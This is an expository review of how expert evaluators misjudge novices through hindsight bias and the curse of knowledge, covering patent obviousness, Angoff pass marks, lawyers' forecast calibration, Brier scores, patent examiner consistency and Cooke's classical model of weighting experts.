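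Hindsight bias affects judges, even though they are practised at disregarding information because they often have to ignore evidence that the law excludes. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) describe judges as excellent decision makers on the whole, who sometimes resist errors that ordinary adults make. Their 2001 study with Chris Guthrie tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors, including hindsight bias. In the hindsight test, the judges read about a lawsuit, learned one of three possible results of the appeal, and then said which result had been most likely beforehand. They tended to choose the result they had just read. The judges did somewhat better than laypeople on two of the five errors, but not on hindsight bias.

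### When extra knowledge makes a verdict harsher or softer

The curse of knowledge makes evaluators severe when they judge a person and lenient when they judge something written for that person. An examiner may assume that any competent candidate would know an answer, which is a concern for panels that set pass marks. An engineer who finds a manual clear may approve it for customers who cannot follow it. If the manual is for something dangerous, the same mistake makes it look more dangerous than it is, because the evaluator overestimates what a novice could do with it. Virologists who forecast how novices will perform in the laboratory could make this mistake.

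In a patent case, an expert who overestimates the ordinary practitioner likewise hurts the patent holder on obviousness and helps on enablement.

Hindsight bias usually makes judgements harsher after a bad outcome and more lenient after a good one. In Caplan and colleagues' study, reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. A hospital that reviews only its disasters will therefore judge its staff too severely, and one that reviews a risky decision that happened to end well may approve it too easily.

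A good result can make a decision look sound, but it can also make the decision look easy, so success does not always earn leniency. Camerer and colleagues expect employers with hindsight bias to punish bad results too much and reward good ones too little, because success seems predictable afterwards. Inventors have the same problem, since the better a solution works, the harder it is to imagine not having thought of it.

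### Whether outcome knowledge is always a bias

*Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay, argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. A reviewer would be foolish to ignore that a surgeon's patients keep dying. The same reasoning partly defends even the anaesthesiologists. A case summary leaves things out, so a reviewer who reads that a patient suffered permanent injury might reasonably suspect that the care was worse than described.

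This defence does not cover earlier experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988). Their participants rated other people's decisions about medical matters and gambles, and understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so they had no reason to infer more of it from the outcome. They still rated the thinking as better when the decision turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count, so they were breaking a rule they accepted.

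Lunney and Johnson object, more fundamentally, that Mandel's patent experiments don't establish bias. Bias is a departure from the truth, and Mandel showed only that two groups of students gave different answers. Nobody knows what share of ordinary practitioners would have found the marked baseball obvious. In the real litigation, two judges thought it obvious, while two judges and a jury did not. The students without hindsight may have been wrong too, especially as they had no training in the field and only a page of information.

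The objection is much weaker against Camerer and colleagues, who had the first group's actual forecasts, or against Hinds, who timed real novices. Both could measure how far off the informed person's estimate was. Nobody can check a judgement made on behalf of patent law's imaginary practitioner this way.

Lunney and Johnson defend hindsight in patent cases. They argue that a patent should reward an inventor whose work turned out to be hard, even if it had looked easy at the start, and that only hindsight can show how hard it was. That may be a good reason to hear about the inventor's failed attempts, but it is a weaker reason to trust a reaction to the finished invention, because a simple solution can take years to find.

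They also criticise Mandel's wording because students without hindsight judged whether *a* solution would be obvious, while the others judged a particular one. Lunney and Johnson ran a similar experiment about an inexpensive toothbrush that would clean as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush. In advance, 48% of students thought a solution would be obvious, and 70% thought so after reading about the actual solution. This 22-point gap was statistically significant but smaller than Mandel's gaps of 52 and 36 points. The smaller gap is a reason not to treat 52 points as typical, but it does not prove that Mandel's wording inflated his results, because the new problem may have been easier to begin with, which left less room for an increase.

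Outcomes sometimes have very little effect on judgements. In a survey based on malpractice cases, researchers asked physicians whether a patient should have seen a specialist. The answers barely changed when the researchers varied what eventually happened to the patient, but changed a good deal when they varied the patient's condition at the original visit. Unlike Caplan and colleagues' reviewers, these physicians had read key quotations from medical experts on each side, and they answered a narrower question than whether the care was appropriate. Either difference might explain why the outcome mattered less here.

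### Remedies

Telling evaluators to ignore what they know is the simplest remedy, but it has a poor record. Mandel gave some participants a warning about hindsight bias based on real model jury instructions, and it did not reduce the effect. An earlier study of accident liability had found the same. Camerer and colleagues' payments for accuracy did not remove the curse of knowledge either, and students who learned the right answer after each company did no better than those who never learned it. Experts in Hinds's study were also resistant to the techniques she tried. Many of the participants had good reasons to try to set their knowledge aside, so they seem to have been unable to do so.

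More elaborate legal tests have not clearly reduced hindsight bias. In a follow-up study, *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), Mandel found that the *Graham* analysis did not solve the problem. He also could not show that requiring a specific suggestion in the prior art helped, although he thought it might for complex technology.

Listing alternatives looks more promising, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Lunney and Johnson gave a third group of students four possible toothbrushes and said that somebody had developed and patented one of them, without revealing which. Only 38% thought the real invention was obvious, about the same as among students with no hindsight. But these students never learned the answer, so they had less knowledge to set aside than a judge who has the patent in front of her. The order of the list may also have mattered, since 90% called the first toothbrush obvious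 and only 6% the last.

A fourth group first wrote down how they would solve the problem themselves, then judged the same four toothbrushes. Of this group, 58% called the real invention obvious. The increase from 38% could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but there is no sign that writing down a solution first protected them against hindsight.

Hiding the outcome works better than asking the evaluator to ignore it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, publishes advice that people who classify diagnostic mistakes should not learn how the patient fared, and that an independent panel should assess the process of care in a structured way. Hiding the outcome is easy when a hospital can remove the last page of a file, but harder when the case is famous or the severity of the outcome prompted the review.

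A patent examiner has to know what an invention is to judge it, but she doesn't have to know from the start. Mandel proposes splitting the decision in two, so that examiners or jurors consider the problem and the prior art before they see the solution. They would then have a record of what they had thought possible, which would make it harder to claim that they had seen the answer all along. The procedure would add a stage to every case, and a juror's failure to solve the problem would not show that an ordinary engineer would also have failed.

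None of this deals with expertise itself, since nobody can hide an expert's twenty years of practice from her. In principle, one could correct her estimate by reversing the weighted average. If an expert who needs 10 minutes for a task predicts 25 for a beginner, and her w is 0.5, the beginner's true time is 40 minutes, but if her w is 0.25, it is 30. An accurate correction therefore needs an accurate estimate of w, which requires data on real beginners doing similar tasks.

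Hinds's results support the simpler approach of asking people with intermediate skill. They know enough to understand the task and remember more than experts do about what made it difficult. A developer who wants to know whether customers will follow instructions might do better to ask a second-year technician than the head of the laboratory. The technician is more likely to miss a subtle technical error, though, so the head of the laboratory should still check that the instructions are correct.

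If the target is a real group, the evaluator can also ask its members or watch them try. In Camerer and colleagues' study, uninformed students' predictions about other uninformed students showed no consistent bias, because the students had no extra information to set aside. But recruiting beginners takes time and money, and they may be unable to tell whether they did the task correctly. AI models asked to play the beginner, like informed people, struggle to set aside what they know.

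## How examiners set a pass mark for a candidate who is barely competent

Examiners who set a fixed pass mark have to predict how a less able person will perform. A medical school that wants to pass everyone who knows enough can ask a panel of experts how many marks a candidate who only just deserves to pass would get. If it failed the bottom tenth of each class instead, a student's result would depend on who else sat the test. The barely competent candidate is imaginary, like patent law's person of ordinary skill, but real candidates take the examination, so researchers can use their results to partly check the experts' predictions.

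### The Angoff method

William Angoff described one of the most widely used procedures in a footnote in 1971. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, reviews the method, which usually works as follows:

1. The judges settle what a barely competent candidate knows and can do.
2. Working alone, each judge imagines 100 such candidates and estimates how many would answer each question correctly.
3. The organisers add up each judge's estimates to get the score that judge expects.
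4. They average these scores across the panel to get the pass mark.

Suppose three judges assess a test of five questions, each worth one mark.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| **Expected score** | **3.0** | **2.5** | **3.5** | **3.0** |

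Judge A expects the candidate to earn 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 3 marks. The average of the three judges' totals is also 3, so the pass mark is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The judges agree about which questions are harder, but Judge B's estimates alone would set the pass mark at 50%, and Judge C's would set it at 70%.

The curse of knowledge can be expected to push the pass mark too high. Judges can also go wrong by estimating what a candidate ought to know. Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, describes how the chair of a vocational examination panel tried to prevent this by telling judges to estimate whether the candidate *would* answer correctly, not whether they *should*. He described the barely competent candidate as someone who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one, and suggested that the judges think of students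 they had taught.

It is debatable whether a pass mark can be wrong. *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching module, presents the measurement specialist Gregory Cizek's definition of standard setting as following a rational system of rules to arrive at a number. The definition does not mention a "true" pass mark. How much a doctor must know to practise is partly a policy choice. But once a panel has described the barely competent candidate, its estimates are predictions of how such candidates will answer, and those predictions can be wrong.

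### Whether the pass mark reflects the candidates or the judges

*Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees or of Judges?* (Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues, 2008) tested whether judges' own knowledge affects their estimates. Thirteen psychiatry registrars (doctors training as specialists) judged two sets of 60 questions, six months apart, from an examination for fifth-year medical students. Angoff judges usually see the correct answers, but these registrars had to answer each question themselves and estimate how many barely competent students would get it right.

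The registrars' estimates averaged 9.3 percentage points higher for questions they answered correctly than for questions they got wrong. The differences between registrars were much larger. On questions they could answer, the most lenient registrar's estimates averaged 27% and 22% in the two sets, while the strictest registrar's averaged 69% and 74%. About three quarters of the variation in strictness came from consistent differences between registrars across the two sets. A student's chance of passing could therefore depend heavily on who sat on the panel.

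The 9.3-point difference does not by itself show that knowledge distorted the estimates. Questions that a registrar can answer are probably easier for students too, so even a perfect judge would have given them higher estimates. In *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff-Style Standard Setting Judgments*, Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016) took account of how difficult the questions seemed and how strict each judge was, and still found that experts who answered a medical licensing question correctly gave significantly different estimates from those who did not.

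This effect could mean that judges who know the answer expect too much of candidates, or that judges who don't know it expect too little. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) raise the second possibility, suggesting that questions on unfamiliar material may seem harder than they are, so requiring every judge to rate every question could make the pass mark too low.

Giving all the judges the answers would remove one source of disagreement. Verheggen and colleagues worry that it would also make the estimates consistently wrong, because a judge who sees the answer can reason backwards from it and underestimate the difficulty, much as in hindsight bias. But in a second study by Margolis and colleagues, giving judges the correct answers had no apparent effect on their estimates, so reading an answer may not have the same effect as already knowing it.

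Verheggen and colleagues recommend choosing judges who could answer all the questions. They say organisers could instead withhold the answers and statistically adjust each judge's estimates for the questions that judge got wrong, but they want more studies before organisers do this routinely. Both proposals treat estimates as better when the judge knows the answer. The study cannot establish that, because it did not compare the estimates with the results of barely competent students.

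### Specialists, generalists and recent graduates

Specialist knowledge does not always change the pass mark. *Content Specificity of Expert Judgments in a Standard-Setting Study* (Plake, 1994) reports an experiment in which 26 college teachers of English, mathematics, science and social studies judged questions on a general education test, both in their own subjects and in the others. The pass marks based on estimates by teachers from other subjects differed little from those based on specialists' estimates. But an English lecturer can probably answer many of the science questions on a general education test, and would be much less useful on a panel for a psychiatry examination.

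Knowing what candidates have learned may matter more than knowing the subject well. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* compared 28 judges from four schools and found no significant difference between the pass marks set by scientists and clinicians, or by novice and experienced judges. Judges who knew the curriculum well set a lower median pass mark than those who knew it less well (p = 0.044). But a test comparing the whole distribution of pass marks found no significant difference, and few judges knew the curriculum less well.

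The largest difference was between recent graduates and question writers. Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999) asked eight recent graduates to judge 146 questions from a progress test, which covers everything medical students should learn during their degree. In a follow-up, fourteen question writers judged the same questions. The graduates' pass mark would have failed 7% of students, and the question writers' would have failed 57%. The two groups largely agreed about which questions were harder, so they differed mainly in how much they expected a barely competent student to know.

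The recent graduates were not necessarily right. They remember being students, which should help them imagine one, and a mark that fails more than half of all students is hard to defend. But they may have been lenient towards people much like themselves, and the fixed pass mark used for comparison would have failed 55% of students.

Mixed panels are an obvious compromise, and a computer simulation supports them. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels with a known correct pass mark. Unless the test was short, panels of about 15 judges with mixed expertise came closest to that mark. The simulation assumed that experts are more accurate but also stricter, so it is not surprising that adding less expert judges helped. Mixing is sensible if real judges behave this way, but the researchers say the finding still has to be confirmed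 in practice.

### Training, discussion and real results

Judges find it hard to predict how barely competent people will do, even when they know them. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers' predictions were less accurate for borderline pupils than for all their pupils, and not very accurate for either. Judges did better in a 1999 study by Laura Goodwin, cited by Ricker, in which their estimates for barely competent candidates differed from the actual results by only 3 percentage points on average.

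Organisers use three main remedies: training, a second round of estimates after discussion, and data on how real candidates answered. In training, judges work through a definition of the barely competent candidate and practise on sample questions. Experience also seems to make judges more consistent. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a panel for the Korean nursing examination judged two mock exams. In the first round of estimates, the standard deviation of the judges' estimates exceeded 20 points for 36 questions on the first exam but only 3 on the second. The second exam may have been easier to judge, though.

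In a second round, judges discuss their estimates and may revise them. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* describes a version in which judges who differ by more than 30% must justify their estimates until they reach a consensus. But discussion cannot supply information that nobody on the panel has, and in Shulruf and colleagues' simulation, a second round without candidates' results made almost no difference to accuracy.

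In Novaković's study, seven judges set pass marks for two short anatomy and physiology tests for fitness instructors. The judges discussed the questions on both tests before revising their estimates, but for one test they also learned what percentage of all candidates had answered each question correctly. Novaković then compared their estimates with the results of borderline candidates, who had scored close to an existing pass mark of 18.

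| | Discussion only | Discussion and results |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 27 | 28 |
| Pass mark before the meeting | 21 | 20 |
| Pass mark after the meeting | 21 | 19 |
| Average score of borderline candidates | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Average number of estimates each judge changed | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results, before | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results, after | 0.19 | 0.79 |

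Real results helped the judges see which questions borderline candidates found hard, while discussion alone did not. Both pass marks stayed above the borderline candidates' average score, as the curse of knowledge would predict. But that comparison assumes 18 was the right pass mark. If the right mark was 21, the candidates scoring around 18 were not borderline. The study also had only one panel, which judged the tests in a fixed order, so the earlier discussion may have influenced the later estimates.

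### Whether real results replace the judges' own views

Critics object that showing judges real results defeats the purpose of asking them. Suppose every judge copied the percentage of all candidates who had answered each question correctly. Those percentages add up to the average candidate's score, which would become the pass mark. Roughly half of the candidates would then fail, however strong or weak the group was. The judges would also agree perfectly, and the organisers might mistake this for a sign of quality. Ricker warns that there is little reason to have judges if their own opinions disappear in this way.

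The best evidence for the objection comes from experiments with false data. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, gave judges for a medical licensing examination accurate results for some questions and altered results for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, warned three panels that some of the results were wrong, without revealing which. These judges relied on the data less than judges in similar studies had, but they seemed to change their estimates about as much whether the data were accurate or not.

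These findings are less damning than they look, because judges who need data to estimate a question's difficulty reliably cannot reasonably be expected to recognise false data. The experiments show that judges rely on the data enough for errors to matter, so organisers must make sure the data are correct.

The main reply is that judges use the results without simply copying them. In Novaković's study, the average candidate scored 16 on the test for which judges saw results. Copying that score would have lowered the pass mark from 20 to 16, but it fell only to 19, and the strict judges remained stricter than the lenient ones. Larger studies suggest that the effect can be larger. Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, analysed 18 panels for three medical licensing examinations. Every panel's pass mark changed significantly after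 the judges saw the results, and most changed enough to affect the failure rate appreciably.

An earlier dissertation with the same title, *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (2011), also examined 18 panels and found no systematic change in the final pass marks. It concludes that judges were not merely adjusting their estimates to match the data. The evidence for this is rather weak, because data could lower a strict panel's mark and raise a lenient panel's mark without any overall trend. A better test is whether the final mark still differs from the average candidate's score, as it did in Novaković's study.

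Judges are predicting how borderline candidates will answer, so showing them only those candidates' results would fit the task better. But Ricker notes that such results are often unavailable, and organisers need at least a provisional pass mark to decide who is borderline.

### Observing borderline candidates instead of imagining them

*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports more than 30 proposed methods for setting standards. It distinguishes "test-centred" methods such as Angoff's, in which judges examine the questions, from "student-centred" ones, in which they examine real candidates.

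In the contrasting groups method, teachers or supervisors who know the candidates' work first sort them into competent and incompetent groups. The candidates then take the test, and the organisers choose the score that best separates the two groups. If most competent candidates score above 55 and most of the others score below it, the pass mark might be 55. The organisers can raise it if passing an incompetent person would do more harm than failing a competent one.

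Borderline regression suits practical examinations, in which an examiner watches each candidate perform a task such as taking a patient's history. The examiner fills in a detailed checklist, which produces a score, and separately gives an overall rating, for example 0 for a fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for a pass and 3 for a good pass. The organisers then fit a straight line that predicts the score from the rating. If the line is

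score = 40 + 12 × rating

then the pass mark is the predicted score for a borderline candidate, which is 40 + 12 × 1 = 52. A simpler version, the borderline group method, uses the typical score of the candidates rated borderline. Regression uses everyone's results, which helps when only a few candidates are borderline.

With these methods, judges do not have to guess how a weaker person would answer, which is the hardest part of the Angoff method. The pass mark still depends on the judges' own standards, however. A consultant who expects too much may rate a competent student as borderline, and that student's good score will then raise the pass mark. In borderline regression, the same examiner usually gives both the checklist score and the overall rating, so one may influence the other. The organisers also have to wait for candidates' results, whereas an Angoff panel can set the pass mark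 before the examination.

Ricker recommends checking pass marks against other evidence, such as candidates' results on another test of the same abilities or, where possible, their performance in real life. Evidence from work is harder to get for a licensing examination, because candidates who fail cannot practise, so nobody learns how well they would have done.

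## How expert judgement is scored for calibration and weighted

Lawyers find out sooner than examining boards whether their judgements were right. If a lawyer writes down her chance of winning before each trial, anyone can work out how far to trust her estimates by comparing them with the results of enough trials.

### A calibration table for lawyers

One result is weak evidence of calibration. A lawyer who gives herself an 80% chance and loses may have been too confident, or she may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky. A calibration table therefore groups forecasts with similar probabilities and shows how often the event happened in each group. A well-calibrated lawyer wins about 80% of the cases in her 80% group.

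Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, collected forecasts from 481 American trial lawyers, each about one real case. The lawyers named the minimum outcome they would count as a win, such as an acquittal or a sum of money, and gave the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers interviewed them again after their cases ended. The success rate given below for the most confident group comes from the UCI News article *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

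| Stated chance of success | Lawyers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | Expected 27% on average, succeeded 48% of the time |
| 46–55% | 97 | Close to the forecasts |
| 56–65% | 65 | No significant difference from the forecasts |
| 66–75% | 119 | Significantly fewer successes than forecast |
| 76–85% | 80 | Significantly fewer successes than forecast |
| 86–100% | 55 | Succeeded 70% of the time |

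Overall, the lawyers expected to succeed 64% of the time and did so 57% of the time. This seven-point gap is smaller than the errors at either end of the confidence range, because the pessimists' unexpected wins cancel out some of the optimists' losses. Since each lawyer had only one case, the table cannot show whether any particular lawyer is well calibrated.

Experience did not improve calibration. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice gave an average forecast of 63% and succeeded 55% of the time, while less experienced lawyers gave 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. One possible reason is that lawyers misremember their results. When the researchers asked whether they had achieved their goal, without reminding them what it was, 66% said yes. Two thirds of those who had missed their goal were pleased with the outcome. People who remember their failures as successes have little reason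 to lower their next forecast. The kind of experience may also matter. An earlier Dutch study, cited by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, found better calibration among criminal lawyers who handled many cases a year in one field.

The researchers also tested a remedy for overconfidence by asking 212 of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving a probability. The average forecast was 64.3% with or without the list, and lawyers who gave themselves a good chance remained overconfident. The list seemed to help only the pessimists, which is surprising because thinking about failure should make them more pessimistic. That group had only 27 people, so the improvement may have been due to chance.

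These lawyers were forecasting their own cases, and part of their job is to sound confident to clients. An expert with no stake in the result might do better. In addition, 331 cases dropped out of the study because the trials were postponed, and nobody knows whether the lawyers had forecast those any better.

### The Brier score and the difference between calibrated and informative

A calibration table takes many forecasts to fill and does not produce a single number for comparing people. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

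Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

The squaring removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a lawyer believes that her chance is 80% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she claims to be certain, she can expect 0.20, which is worse. Statisticians call a score "proper" when reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score.

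Suppose three lawyers forecast the same ten cases, and the client wins five of them.

| | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Lawyer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50% for every case | 80% for five cases, 20% for the rest | 95% for five cases, 5% for the rest |
| Wins | 5 of 10 | 4 of the first five, 1 of the rest | 4 of the first five, 1 of the rest |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
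| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the client won in each group of cases. For Lawyer C it is (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. Resolution measures how well the lawyer separates strong cases from weak ones, as the average squared gap between each group's win rate and the overall rate of 50%. The three numbers fit together as

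Brier score = calibration error − resolution + 0.25

where 0.25 is the overall win rate times the overall loss rate, and reflects how uncertain the cases were to begin with.

Anyone who chose an expert on calibration alone might pick Lawyer A, who is perfectly calibrated but almost useless because she tells every client the same thing. Lawyer B is just as well calibrated and also informative. Lawyer C is overconfident but still does better than Lawyer A, and a client who knew her record could correct for this by reading her 95% as 80%.

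### Legal experts against a statistical model

Experts with no position of their own to defend can still predict less accurately than a fairly crude formula. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Kim, Ruger and colleagues, 2004) and *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) report one team's attempt to predict the outcome of every case in the US Supreme Court's term that began in October 2002. The team recruited 83 legal experts, mostly academics, 38 of whom had clerked for the justices. Each expert predicted cases in his or her own field before oral argument.

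The statistical model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, who had brought it, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It was based on patterns in 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices and used no information about the law itself. It predicted 75.0% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59.1% for the experts.

The experts predicted individual justices' votes about as well as the model, with 67.9% correct against 66.7%. But they did worst on Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. So which forecaster looked better depended on the question asked. The experts did better on technical disputes about procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, for example, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously uphold the lower court's ruling, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

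The evidence that the model beat the typical expert is fairly strong (p = 0.025), though it covers only one term. Martin and colleagues also took the majority view of the experts on each case, and these panels were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in 7. The model did better than the panels, but its lead could be due to chance, whether ties count as wrong (p = 0.067) or are assumed to be right about as often as the experts' other predictions (p = 0.262).

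The study measures accuracy but not calibration. Experts could only answer "affirm" or "reverse", so one who was 51% sure gave the same answer as one who was 99% sure. If the experts had given probabilities, the researchers could have checked whether they at least knew which cases were hard.

### Patent examiners applying one standard

Patent examiners also answer yes or no, but most of their decisions get no later ruling. Researchers can still measure whether different examiners apply the same standard. American examiners all work under the same statute, and supervisors mostly assign applications within a technical area without regard to merit, often by the last digit of the serial number. If one examiner grants 60% of her applications and a colleague in the same area grants 80%, they are most likely applying different standards.

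Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2002), in *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, traced 298,441 patents to 196 examiners and found that the examiners differed consistently, even within the same area of technology, in measures such as how long approval took and how often later patents cited the ones they approved. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that examiners with at least five years' experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than those in their first two years. The most experienced examiners also added fewer earlier patents to the list of prior art.

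Time pressure explains some of this. Examiners usually have to work faster after a promotion. For applications about artificial intelligence, the time allowed per application fell from 45.1 hours at one junior pay grade to 23.4 hours at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used 1.4 million applications to follow the same examiners through their promotions. As their time roughly halved, their grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The study compares each examiner with her earlier self, so the rise cannot be due to strict examiners leaving the office, which Lemley and Sampat could not rule out. The law also pushes hurried examiners towards leniency, since they must grant a patent unless they find grounds to reject it.

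This is evidence of inconsistency, which is a different fault from poor calibration. Examiners state no probabilities, and a grant rate cannot show who is right. Lemley and Sampat say as much about their own results. (The "calibration sessions" in which psychiatrists bring their ratings of AI outputs into line have the same limit.)

Researchers have had little success finding a standard of correctness against which to score patent examiners' decisions. Experienced American examiners were more likely than new ones to grant applications that the European Patent Office had rejected, but Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the European decisions as correct. Cockburn and colleagues used court rulings on 182 patents, just over half of which the Federal Circuit had held invalid, and found no sign that the examiner's experience made a difference. But litigated patents are unusual, and because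 they have all been granted, they can't show when an examiner wrongly refused an application.

Citations are no better for checking examiners' decisions, because the two research teams interpret them in opposite ways. Frakes and Wasserman take a fall in later citations as a sign that hurried examiners let through weaker patents. Cockburn and colleagues found that courts were more likely to strike down patents from examiners whose patents attracted *more* citations, and they interpret the higher citation counts as a sign that those examiners were generous.

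Another approach is to judge evaluators by their own standards instead of against an outside answer. *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) did this for the patent offices of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and China. In every office, fewer than 10% of grants were mistakes by this measure. Japan had the highest share, largely because its standard was stricter. An office could improve its score by lowering its standard, so the score should be read as a measure of consistency rather than quality.

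### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

Engineers and scientists often need a number that nobody can measure yet, and the experts they ask often disagree. Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to handle this in 1988, which people now call the classical model. It tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

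1. The organisers write target questions, about the unknown quantities, and calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts do not.
2. For each question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one.
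3. The organisers give each expert a calibration score and an information score, based on the calibration questions.
4. They multiply the two scores, drop any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and set the remaining weights in proportion to the products.
5. They use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

The calibration questions should come from the experts' own field, because organisers can't assess a volcanologist's judgement of volcanoes from her guess at the population of Venice.

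An expert's calibration score is the probability that she would do as badly as she did, or worse, by chance if her ranges were accurate. The range from her low value to her high value should contain the truth 90% of the time, so she should expect one of ten true values to fall outside. If three do, her score is about 0.07. With four outside it drops to 0.013, and with five to 0.002. The full version also checks how often the truth falls on each side of her middle value. Colson and Cooke prefer the name "statistical accuracy" because engineers tend to assume that "calibration" means adjusting the experts like instruments.

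The information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert who estimates that 5% to 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard scores higher than one who estimates 3% to 90%. In a typical study, experts' information scores differ by a factor of about three, but their calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so very narrow ranges cannot make up for bad calibration.

Here is an example with two experts and ten calibration questions.

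| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 3 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.026 |
| Weight | 73% | 27% |

Suppose the target question is how many people a chemical leak would injure. Expert A's answers imply a 20% chance of more than 100 injuries, and Expert B's imply 60%. The weighted estimate is 0.73 × 20% + 0.27 × 60%, or about 31%. Equal weights would give 40%. If the cut-off were 0.05, Expert B would drop out and the estimate would be 20%. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

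The calibration score measures how strong the evidence is that an expert is poorly calibrated, and that evidence grows with the number of questions. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth 20% of the time would score about 0.26 with two misses in ten questions and about 0.002 with 20 misses in 100, although she is equally overconfident in both cases. Scores from different studies are comparable only between experts who answered the same number of questions, and the same limit applies within a study.

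### The case for equal weights

With ten calibration questions, an expert's weight depends a lot on luck. If Expert B had missed three true values instead of four, her weight would have been 67%, and the estimate would have been 47% instead of 31%. Giving everyone the same weight avoids this problem. It also removes the need to write calibration questions or to tell eminent scientists that their opinions received no weight.

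A fair test of the weights has to use questions that played no part in setting them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran such a test on 33 studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and between 7 and 17 calibration questions. They used 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts, and averaged the results over all the ways to make that split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. In an easier test, which scored the forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weights won in 32 studies.

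But winning here means having the higher product of calibration and information. On fresh questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the calibration score of the equal-weighted ones, but about twice the information because their ranges were much narrower. That trade might suit someone choosing between two similar designs, but it might not suit someone deciding how high to build a flood wall, because a range that is too narrow could exclude the flood the wall needs to hold back.

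Earlier tests were less favourable. Clemen, who first asked how the weights would do on new questions, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it improves her record, so she gets more weight when the weights are tested on that question. They also report large differences between some of Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

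The point about fairness is a good one, though it comes from the inventor of the method and a collaborator. They also cite an analysis of the older studies by Eggstaff and colleagues, which found that the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because they come from splitting the same few dozen studies in many ways.

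People who choose equal weights still have to decide what to average. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can give a badly misleading result. If one expert's 90% range is 1 to 2 and another's is 9 to 10, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead leaves both original ranges plausible. Forecasts made by averaging the experts' values failed a standard statistical test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies. Finding one excellent expert is not a safe alternative to a panel, because even the best-calibrated expert failed the test in 7 of the studies.

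### What could serve as a known answer for AI risk
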